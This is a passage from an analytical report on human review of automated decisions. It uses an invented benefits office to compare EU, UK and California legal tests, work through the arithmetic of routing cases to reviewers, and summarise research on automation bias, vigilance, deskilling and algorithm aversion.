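On human involvement, the draft seems to continue the ICO's existing approach. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that involvement must still be active and not tokenistic. The ICO's earlier guidance on AI spelled out what it expected of reviewers:

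- they check the recommendation and do not apply it routinely;
- they have the authority and competence to go against it;
- they weigh and interpret it, considering all the available input data and other factors too.

The clerk meets part of the second condition and little else. Her case is not isolated, since the ICO's draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

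The draft also excludes systems that merely apply rules a human has already set, such as one that accepts or declines payment cards by type, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. In the benefits office, software that returns any form without a signature might be excluded for this reason, but the model would not be, because no official wrote a rule that produces its scores.

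### California's three conditions

California's rules on automated decision-making technology give the most explicit definition of human involvement. They apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet all three of these conditions:

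- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They will have to tell people about it beforehand, give them access to information about its use and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. They must also assess the risks. The rules cover businesses and decisions such as lending, housing and hiring, so they would not apply to a public benefits office but would apply to a private lender that gave a clerk the same screen and 72 seconds.

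The lender's clerk clearly meets the third condition. She might meet the first if someone has taught her what a score of 40 means and when the model tends to go wrong. She fails the second because she has no other information to analyse.

The definition does not mention time. Some commenters asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time", citing the danger of automation bias. The agency declined, saying that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources. Businesses complained that nobody could review every relevant piece of information, and the agency replied that the rules don't require reviewers to do so. It also said that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage". These replies help show how the regulator reads its own rules, but a business could point out in court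 that the text sets no minimum time.

### What evidence would settle each test

The clerk would probably fail every test for much the same reason, which is that she sees only a score. Her authority to change results is of little use when she has no basis for changing them. More time would not help, because she could look at the score for 12 minutes without learning why it was wrong.

| Test | Main point against the clerk | Evidence that would help settle it | If software decided alone |
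|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The score all but determines the result | How closely outcomes follow scores, and what else clerks use when they depart from them | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| Dutch guidance on Article 22 | She cannot consider factors outside the model | Screen designs, time targets, training records and supervision arrangements | As above |
| UK GDPR | Her involvement is a token gesture | Records of what she considered, and her reasons for changing or keeping results | Allowed with safeguards, with strict limits for sensitive data |
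| California's rules | She has no other information to analyse | Whether she can explain a score, which documents she opened, and whether she can change a result herself | Notice, access and opt-out rights, and a risk assessment |

The case would be harder if the office showed her the complete file but still gave her only 72 seconds, a tenth of the time a careful review takes. Under the EU guidelines, she would struggle to show that she had considered all the relevant data. A Californian lender could argue that its clerk needs to analyse only some of the file, and that an experienced person can do this quickly in simple cases. In the UK, the outcome would depend on whether the ICO regarded a quick look as active involvement.

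Logs would be important in any of these disputes. If they showed that she opened the income records in 2% of cases, the office could hardly claim that she weighed the evidence in the other 98%. Logs showing that she opened every document would be less conclusive, since a person can open a document without reading it. An investigator might ask her to explain a sample of her recent decisions, or compare the reasons she recorded with the files.

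The two tests would also require different evidence. In SCHUFA, the Court looked mainly at how much the score influenced the outcome, which an investigator can study from records without interviewing staff. California's definition mostly concerns the reviewer's knowledge, conduct and powers. A business could therefore be ready for one inquiry but not the other. For example, a training certificate would help with California's first condition but would not show that a bank's decisions depart from the scores it buys.

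Suppose, finally, that the benefits office hires enough staff to give each file 12 minutes, shows them everything and trains them well. Its clerks would probably pass every test in the table, because they would take a real part in the decisions. But none of the tests sets a minimum detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The clerks could read each file conscientiously, catch only 180 of the month's 1,800 errors, and still count as meaningfully involved. The claimants affected by the other 1,620 errors would be worse off in one respect than if software had decided alone, because they could not use Article 22 to demand human intervention, though they might still have an ordinary right of appeal. To prove that its clerks were effective, the office would need to know which recommendations had been wrong, how many of those the clerks corrected, and how many correct ones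 they wrongly changed.

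## Choosing which decisions people review

The hypothetical benefits office makes 60,000 decisions a month, and reviewing them all carefully would take 12,000 hours a month, the work of 100 reviewers. If the office has only ten, they can spend 72 seconds on every case, or they can review 6,000 carefully and let the other 54,000 go out unread. Whether review helps claimants at all can depend on which 6,000 they choose.

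### When review removes more errors than it adds

Reviewers miss some errors and introduce others. Suppose the office's reviewers catch 60% of the incorrect recommendations they see (the detection rate) and wrongly change 5% of the correct ones (the false override rate). A real office would have to measure its own rates.

If the office picks 6,000 cases at random, they will contain about 180 errors and 5,820 correct decisions. The reviewers correct 108 errors but wrongly change 291 correct decisions, leaving 183 more errors than if nobody had reviewed anything. If the office can instead rank cases by risk, and the riskiest tenth holds half of all the errors, the same reviewers working at the same pace on that tenth would see 900 errors and 5,100 correct decisions. They would correct 540 errors and wrongly change 255 correct decisions, leaving 285 fewer errors than with no review.

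The break-even condition follows from this arithmetic. If *p* is the share of reviewed cases that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

This is the same as requiring *p* to exceed *f* / (*d* + *f*). With the office's figures, that threshold is 0.05 / 0.65, or 7.7%, so more than one in 13 reviewed cases must be wrong. Errors made up 3% of the random tenth and 15% of the ranked tenth. A ranking breaks even if it puts about 26% of all errors into the tenth that people review.

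The office could also try to make its reviewers more accurate. When 3% of decisions are wrong, review reduces errors only if the detection rate is more than 32 times the false override rate. That ratio would be hard to reach under the plan to show people every case for 72 seconds. If hurried reviewers wrongly overrode just 1% of the correct decisions, they would have to correct about a third of the errors before review reduced the total number of errors.

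The condition counts every error equally, which an office may not want to do. Suppose the reviewers read only refusals, 3% of which are wrong, and the office considers wrongly refusing someone three times as bad as wrongly paying someone. The break-even share then falls to 2.7%, so even a random selection of refusals is worth reviewing. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which concerns content moderation, also accounts for the reviewer's time. It compares the cost of a review, based on the reviewer's hourly rate, with the cost of an undetected error, based on the revenue lost when customers leave. A benefits office couldn't use that method, because its claimants have nowhere else to go and a wrong refusal might cost it nothing.

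### Uncertainty and disagreement

One way to find likely errors is to send people the cases where the model is least sure, but this misses errors the model makes confidently. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three small language models on numerical questions about company filings. Wang called an answer confident if the model gave the same answer in eight further attempts. On the main set of questions, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

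Wang then supposed that people could review a fifth of the answers. If they chose the answers that looked least certain from the model's outputs, they would see 32% to 38% of all errors, compared with 20% if they chose at random. But they would see only 7% to 25% of the confident errors, so in the worst cases they would see more of these by choosing at random.

A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, did better. With it, reviewers would have seen 38% to 45% of all errors and 26% to 40% of the confident ones. But the benefits office would need access to the model's internals, which vendors rarely give, and would have to train the probe on its own cases, since Wang's probes lost accuracy when moved from one set of financial questions to another.

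Uncertainty scores also depend on technical choices that a manager may never hear about. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used eight set-ups of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 topics. The set-ups were about equally accurate, but a rule that sent people every output scoring below 0.99 would have flagged 0.9% of outputs under one set-up and 41.0% under another. At the benefits office, that would mean 540 cases a month or 24,600. This may be partly because the software sometimes read the score before the model had reached its final answer, but a real office could easily make the same mistake. Reviewing the 6,000 lowest-scoring cases, instead of everything below a fixed score, would at least keep the workload steady.

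Another approach is to run each case through several models and review the ones on which they disagree. In Yorke's experiment, the set-ups disagreed on 291 of the 1,199 questions for which all eight gave a label. On another 191, all eight agreed with each other but not with the human coders. Those 191 make up about half of the cases in which the default set-up differed from the coders, and none of them would have reached a reviewer. (The coders may have been wrong about some.)

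Eight versions of one model are likely to share blind spots, and a model from another vendor may share some of them too. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that different vendors' models often learn from overlapping public data. Ghanem suggests measuring shared blind spots by comparing how often the checking model misses the first model's errors with how often it misses errors from an independent source. If it misses the first model's errors more often, agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that a decision is correct than it seems.

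### Learning from past corrections

An office can also rank cases by what its reviewers have found before. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tried this on a cancer research task in which a model uses a patient's drug history to identify where one line of treatment ends and the next begins. Transitions involving a transplant made up 8.7% of all transitions between treatments but 34% of the model's errors, largely because the records often didn't state why the patient had the transplant. Changes to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of transitions but only 5.4% of errors.

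The method groups similar decisions and estimates each group's chance of error from how often clinicians have overturned the model in that group. It begins with a prior estimate, which has the same weight as four reviewed cases. Suppose the benefits office first assumes that 10% of recommendations on claims with irregular earnings are wrong, and its reviewers then overturn 10 of the first 40. The new estimate is (10 + 4 × 0.10) / (40 + 4), or 24%, and these claims move up the queue.

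Oni and colleagues simulated the process with records from 136 patients. They measured how many patients clinicians had to review before no more than 5% of the whole group still had an uncorrected error:

| How clinicians chose whom to review | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| By past corrections | 44.6% |
| By perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

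This is a large saving, but the sample was small and covered only one disease. The simulation also treated every clinician's answer as correct, so review could never add errors.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that when capacity is fixed, people should get the cases where they are most accurate relative to the model. These are not always the riskiest cases. Suppose the benefits model is right on about 60% of claims from self-employed people and reviewers are right on about 65%, while for claimants who have just moved house the model is right on about 80% and reviewers on about 98%. The self-employed claims are riskier, but reviewing them raises accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 18 for the house moves. The break-even condition is closely related, because *p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f* is the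 gain in accuracy from reviewing a group of cases. An office that could estimate this gain for each kind of case should review those with the largest gain first and stop where the gain reaches zero.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that multiplies the chance of error by how easily a reviewer could fix it and how much harm it would do, then divides by the cost of the review. The score was tested on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review a fifth. Ranking by risk alone selected almost as many wrong answers as ranking by the full score, but the available evidence could correct only about 43 of them, compared with 102 under the full score. Ranking by risk alone left 88.1% of all wrong answers uncorrected, while the full score left 71.6%.

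In this test, fixed rules made the corrections instead of people. The gain also came with a drawback, because the queue favoured errors that were easy to fix. In one run, it included none of the answers that had overstated the scope of a finding. At the benefits office, arithmetic slips could similarly take up review time needed for harder questions, such as whether two claimants live as a couple. The office could reserve part of its review capacity for these harder questions.

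### How far routing concentrates errors

Some recent results suggest that it is optimistic to assume a tenth of cases could hold half of the errors. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a study of labelling for online shopping in which the software sent 21.7% of cases to people. The basic model was right on 39.7% of those cases, compared with 68.0% overall, so they held about 41% of its errors. In both this study and Wang's, the cases chosen for review were about twice as likely to be wrong as the average case. To break even, the benefits office needs a factor of about 2.6. Its errors are much rarer, so a ranking could concentrate them more, but the office would have to show that its own ranking does so.

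The strongest evidence for routing comes from breast cancer screening, where cases are also rare. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a process in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read the scan. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

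*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2% reduction in reading work. Routing was not the only reason for the good results, because the AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Every scan still had at least one human reader, whereas no person would review 54,000 of the benefits office's decisions.

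### Stakes, adverse outcomes and appeals

Many organisations choose cases without estimating the risk of error. One approach is to review the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong, or would be hardest to undo. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of five criteria for deciding how much to automate, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. But high-stakes decisions are not necessarily more likely to be wrong. If 3% of them are wrong, as elsewhere, reviewers will still introduce more errors than they correct, and the office must be able to argue that the errors corrected are much worse than those introduced. The office would do better to rank the high-stakes decisions by their risk of error. It may also misjudge the stakes, since a claim form rarely shows that the claimant is a week from eviction.

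Reviewing only adverse outcomes, such as refusals, is easier to administer and to explain to the public, but it may not solve the capacity problem. If the office refuses a fifth of its claims, it has 12,000 refusals a month, twice what ten careful reviewers can read. The reviewers would also never see awards that were too low, or overpayments that claimants would later have to repay. And because they could only turn refusals into awards, the office might not notice if the model began approving claims it should refuse.

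Appeals let the people affected choose which decisions are reviewed, and they often know facts that the file omits. But most people don't appeal. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the American health policy research organisation KFF, covers the private alternative to the US public health insurance scheme for older people. It reports that patients appealed 11.5% of the refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed. So appeals changed about 9% of all the refusals. Nobody knows how many of the refusals that weren't appealed were wrong, and the reversal rate can't be applied to them because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

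Appeals are even rarer in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. Patients there appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2024, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials appealed, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. Reversal rates also vary between programmes. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, published in August 2026, gives 67% for Medicare Advantage, 47% for Medicaid managed care and 43% for the marketplaces. An office that used appeals to measure its model's accuracy would learn little about people who gave up, and nothing about overpayments, which claimants have no reason to contest.

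### Why some reviews must be random

With every targeted method, the office learns whether a decision was right only if someone reviews it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, explain how this can cause errors in software that learns which cases to send to people. Suppose the model happens to be right on the first few claims reviewed at some confidence level. The software then rates the model as reliable at that level and stops sending such claims for review. If that rating is wrong, no further reviews will correct it.

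The proposed remedy is to have the software assume that the model is less accurate than the evidence so far suggests, especially where there are few reviews, so that it keeps sending cases to reviewers until it has learned enough. This works well under assumptions that include experts who are always right and a model whose accuracy at each confidence level never changes. But a benefits model's accuracy could change whenever the rules or the claimants do. The office therefore always needs people to review a random sample of the decisions that the software would not otherwise send them.

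A study of German breast screening shows what such reviews can find. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), AI tagged 56.7% of 461,818 scans as normal, but radiologists read those scans anyway and found 45 of the study's 2,881 cancers among them. The researchers could then estimate that if clinics stopped reading the "normal" scans, screening with AI would still find 16.7% more cancers than screening without it. If the clinics had stopped reading those scans without this check, they would not have known what they were missing until some of the women fell ill.

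The same study suggests that auditors should not see the model's verdict. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds over scans tagged normal and 30 seconds over unclassified ones. They found 20 cancers in 154,891 "normal" scans when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and 25 in 107,164 when neither did, a rate about 1.8 times as high. The radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so the two sets of scans may have differed, but the tag may also have made some radiologists less careful.

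Suppose one of the ten reviewers spends each month checking 600 cases chosen at random from those not routed for review. If the ranking works as well as assumed earlier, about 1.7% of those decisions are wrong, so the sample will contain about ten errors. That is too few to estimate the error rate precisely, because ten errors in 600 cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.8% to 3%. After six months, with 60 errors in 3,600 cases, the range narrows to between 1.3% and 2.1%. These ranges assume that the reviewer finds every error. If the reviewer finds only 60% of them, the office would estimate an error rate of about 1% instead of 1.7%.

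The break-even condition implies that an audit of cases that are 98% correct will do more harm than good if the auditor's changes take effect directly. At the detection and false override rates given earlier, the auditor would correct about six errors a month and wrongly change about 30 correct decisions. The office should therefore use the audit for measurement and have a second person confirm any change before it reaches a claimant.

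### Matching the timing to the harm

The office must also decide when people review a case. It can use one of the three categories of oversight measure in the draft European standard, or require approval before a decision takes effect. These four options suit different kinds of harm.

| Timing | Suitable when | Example from the invented office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before effect | Harm is serious and hard to undo, and the decision can wait | A caseworker reads the file before the office stops a disability benefit | Everyone in the queue waits, including people whose decisions were right |
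| Alert-triggered intervention | Trouble leaves a recognisable sign | Refusals in one district double overnight, and a supervisor holds the letters | Problems that trigger no alert go unnoticed |
| Continuous monitoring | Harm spreads quickly across many cases | A supervisor watches the monthly payment run and can halt it | Totals conceal individual errors |
| Later review | The office can put errors right before anyone suffers much | An auditor checks last week's small increases in awards | It comes too late for people who could not wait |

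Ghanem suggests comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When a person must approve a decision before it takes effect, the comparison should include the time the case waits for review. Suppose the office sends 6,500 cases a month to reviewers who can handle 6,000. After six months the backlog is 3,000 cases, and a new case waits about two weeks for a 12-minute review. The method of Saketos and colleagues accounts for this by counting the delay each referral causes for later cases, so when the queue is long, a case is referred only if its chance of error is higher.

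Alerts can be efficient when they follow an independent human judgement. In the German study, if a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed a "safety net" alert prompting the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts among 260,739 women, and 204 of the alerts, or about one in 11, led to a cancer diagnosis. A benefits office could similarly have caseworkers decide first and warn them only if the model's output strongly contradicts their decision. That would suit the few cases that caseworkers already decide themselves, but not the 54,000 that no person sees.

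### When nobody can react in time

Sometimes none of these timings works. Gaube and colleagues note that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting models. In a simpler case, the benefits office's emergency-payment agent may send a wrong payment before a supervisor sees it on the screen.

The office can slow the process down. If it held each payment for an hour, a duty officer could check the unusual ones, and most claimants would still get their money the same day. It can also restrict the agent, for example to small payments to bank accounts already on file. This would limit the loss from any one mistake, though payments would still be irreversible.

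Ghanem describes narrowing as setting an "action envelope". An accountable person decides beforehand what the system may do and within what bounds, the system acts at full speed inside them, and people audit its actions afterwards. An action outside the envelope waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the system may not take it. Ghanem argues for the design but offers no experiment to support it, and leaves the organisation to decide how much harm counts as low.

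Ghanem asks that actions inside the envelope be reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate. In a benefits office, the claimant's timescale matters more. The office may accept taking three weeks to restore a wrongly stopped benefit, but that is too late to help a claimant pay rent due in one week.

Some decisions should not be automated, because delay would not give anyone time to examine them properly and tighter limits would not make the harm acceptable. Cutting off all of a household's payments on suspicion of fraud is a plausible example. The model might still gather documents, but a caseworker would have to investigate and decide, so the office could make only as many of these decisions as its caseworkers had time for.

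## Why reviewers miss errors

A caseworker in the invented benefits office might approve a wrong refusal because she trusts the model more than the file, or because she read the recommendation first and it influenced how she read the file. Her attention might have drifted, or she might have stopped expecting to find errors. She might have had only 72 seconds, or forgotten how to average irregular earnings. The log would show the same click in each case, but the remedies differ. More time would help if she was rushed but would do little if she had forgotten how to do the calculation.

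### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, defines two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as when a caseworker signs a refusal that the system wrongly recommended. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, as when, because no alert appeared, a caseworker overlooks a supplement the claimant is owed.

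*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

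Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. They averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 84.9%. These averages include the three cases without planted errors, so the effect on the three with errors was probably larger.

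Errors of omission are harder to study because there is no wrong suggestion to examine. In the German breast screening data, radiologists found fewer cancers among scans tagged "normal" when they used the AI viewer. This is consistent with errors of omission, but the radiologists chose when to use the viewer.

Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians given wrong advice were no less accurate when it was attributed to an AI than when it was attributed to a human expert. If so, warning caseworkers about computers in particular may be too narrow. People also differ in how easily they defer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that participants from the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification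 tasks less often than members of the public did. A background in AI made no significant difference.

### Anchoring on the recommendation

Anchoring is the tendency for the first figure or judgment a person sees to pull their own estimate towards it. It can affect even a reviewer who doesn't trust the system at all. Suppose the benefits model proposes an award of €240 a month and the right amount is €400. A sceptical caseworker might raise it to €300 and believe she has checked the award independently.

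*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first without and then with advice from an AI. The key question was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of the 560 assessments.

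This rate is far lower than the failure rates in the mammogram experiment, but the two are not directly comparable because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. The experts may also have kept their answers because they had already committed to them. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw the recommendation reduced over-reliance.

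A reviewer who decides before seeing the system's recommendation may anchor on her own answer and dismiss a correct recommendation. The best order is not settled. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion.

### Declining vigilance

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour. The task was easy and the observers knew what to look for, so neither misplaced trust nor lack of skill explains the decline.

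The closest equivalent in the benefits office is the supervisor who watches the monthly payment run and can halt it. A caseworker who reads files has more to do, so Mackworth's result applies less directly to her. Rotating people between tasks would be a natural remedy in the supervisor's case, but better training in benefits law would not.

Most experiments on people working with AI are too short to show much about vigilance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined 74 such studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that participants typically completed about 30 cases in a single session. A benefits reviewer with 72 seconds per file would finish 30 cases in 36 minutes, soon after the point at which Mackworth's observers began to miss more signals.

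### Errors that are rare

People are also more likely to miss things that seldom occur. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner. This can happen to someone who is fresh and alert, so rest breaks alone won't solve it.

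When 3% of recommendations are wrong, a benefits reviewer sees about one error in every 33 files. At 12 minutes a file, she would read for more than six hours between errors. Ranking cases by risk could help by putting more errors in front of reviewers, who may also look harder if errors make up 15% of what they see instead of 3%.

It is risky to apply detection rates from experiments to real work, where errors are rarer. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases in the mammogram study and in half of the cases given to the treatment-group doctors in Pakistan. Reviewers in an office where 3% of outputs are wrong might catch a smaller share of errors because they stop expecting them. They might also catch a larger share, since researchers choose the errors they plant and may make them unusually convincing. The office would have to measure its own detection rate.

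### Time pressure and workload

In the tumour-cell experiment, experts abandoned correct answers for wrong ones about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their mistakes were larger under pressure. The researchers had too few usable cases for a formal statistical test, so this finding is only suggestive. If time pressure had the same effect in the benefits office, the number of wrong approvals might stay stable while the sums involved grew.

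Even reviewers with plenty of time may let errors stand when correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Many offices build this extra work into their software by accident. If approving a claim takes one click but overriding the model means filling in three boxes and writing a reason, the caseworker has a small incentive to agree every time.

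*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. One explanation is limited attention. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military that complacency and automation bias both arise from how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their review. A caseworker with many cases waiting has good reason to pay less attention to a system that is usually right, and telling her to concentrate would not reduce her workload.

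### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate industrial plants and other complex systems because they regard human operators as unreliable, yet leave those operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. An operator who once ran the process now monitors it and takes over when something goes wrong.

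Bainbridge saw several ironies in having operators monitor automated systems. A company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. Skills fade without use, yet the operator has to step in when conditions are abnormal and require more skill than usual. The first generation of monitors may cope because they once did the work by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. For these reasons, Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, might require the greatest investment in operator training.

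The same could happen at the benefits office. If the model settles the 54,000 claims that nobody reviews, new caseworkers will face difficult cases without first learning the rules on ordinary ones. Their detection rate could fall over several years even if the model, the workload and their attitude to AI stay the same.

Evidence that AI causes such a decline is recent and still thin. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. If the doctors did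 lose skill, they lost it within months, despite being experienced. Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy, but it takes time that managers may have hoped to save.

### When reviewers reject good advice

These mechanisms all make reviewers accept too much, but reviewers also reject correct outputs. In a large experiment on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals often rejected an AI's advice even though following it would have improved their results (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

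The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To measure how well they would perform as employees, the researchers had them add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To measure how they would behave as borrowers, the researchers lent them 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and let them decide how much to repay.

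The team then trained two kinds of model to predict the results. The "generic" AI used each applicant's gender and nationality along with age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality, and was somewhat less accurate.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some with the fair AI and some with the generic AI. Both AIs graded each applicant and showed how each characteristic contributed to the grade. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had performed well.

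The experiment measured three outcomes. On reliance, the professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, barely more often than if they had tossed a coin, and they followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. On performance, they gained nothing from the advice, as these averages show:

| | Amount repaid on a loan of 100 | Correct sums by the person hired |
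|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| If they had always followed the generic AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| If they had always followed the fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The gap may overstate the AI's advantage, because the researchers trained the models on data from these same applicants and did not use a separate test set. But the professionals working alone did no better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

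The third outcome was discrimination. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, but German professionals continued to disfavour Italians. The generic AI moved choices towards men and Germans. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), says that this shift produced discrimination against women. The longer report describes its detailed results more cautiously, as a reduced bias against men overall and a bias against women among male professionals.

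Advice that people rarely followed could still change whom they chose overall, because a small push in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, can shift the totals. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices just as much with AI as without it, so their biases and the AI's combined instead of cancelling out. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, rather than automation bias.

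The professionals had little insight into their own use of the AI. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed it than the others, so a benefits office couldn't learn how much its caseworkers rely on a model by asking them. People with the generic AI also rated it as fair as others rated the fair one, despite the warning. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

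In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, choosing three of five candidates for interview. Without AI, or with an unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Wilson told the University of Washington's news service that people accepted the AI's biases unless those biases were obvious (*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

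The designs of the two experiments may explain much of the difference in their results. Wilson and colleagues deliberately made the main candidates about equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject a suggestion and might have used it to break a tie. The European professionals had stated their own preferences beforehand, and those with the generic AI had received an explicit warning. Neither study supports a single figure for how far people follow AI, but both found that people passed on some of a biased system's discrimination. That finding matters most to a benefits office whose model refuses single parents too often.

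Doctors can also give good advice too little weight. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same scan.

### Whether people and AI do better together

One of the flawed assumptions the EDPS lists is that systems combining people and machines work better. The largest test of this idea is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically summarizes 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much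 as a reviewer does.

The meta-analysis measured performance, such as accuracy or error, not discrimination or reliance. To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread in scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. On these measures, an organisation would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

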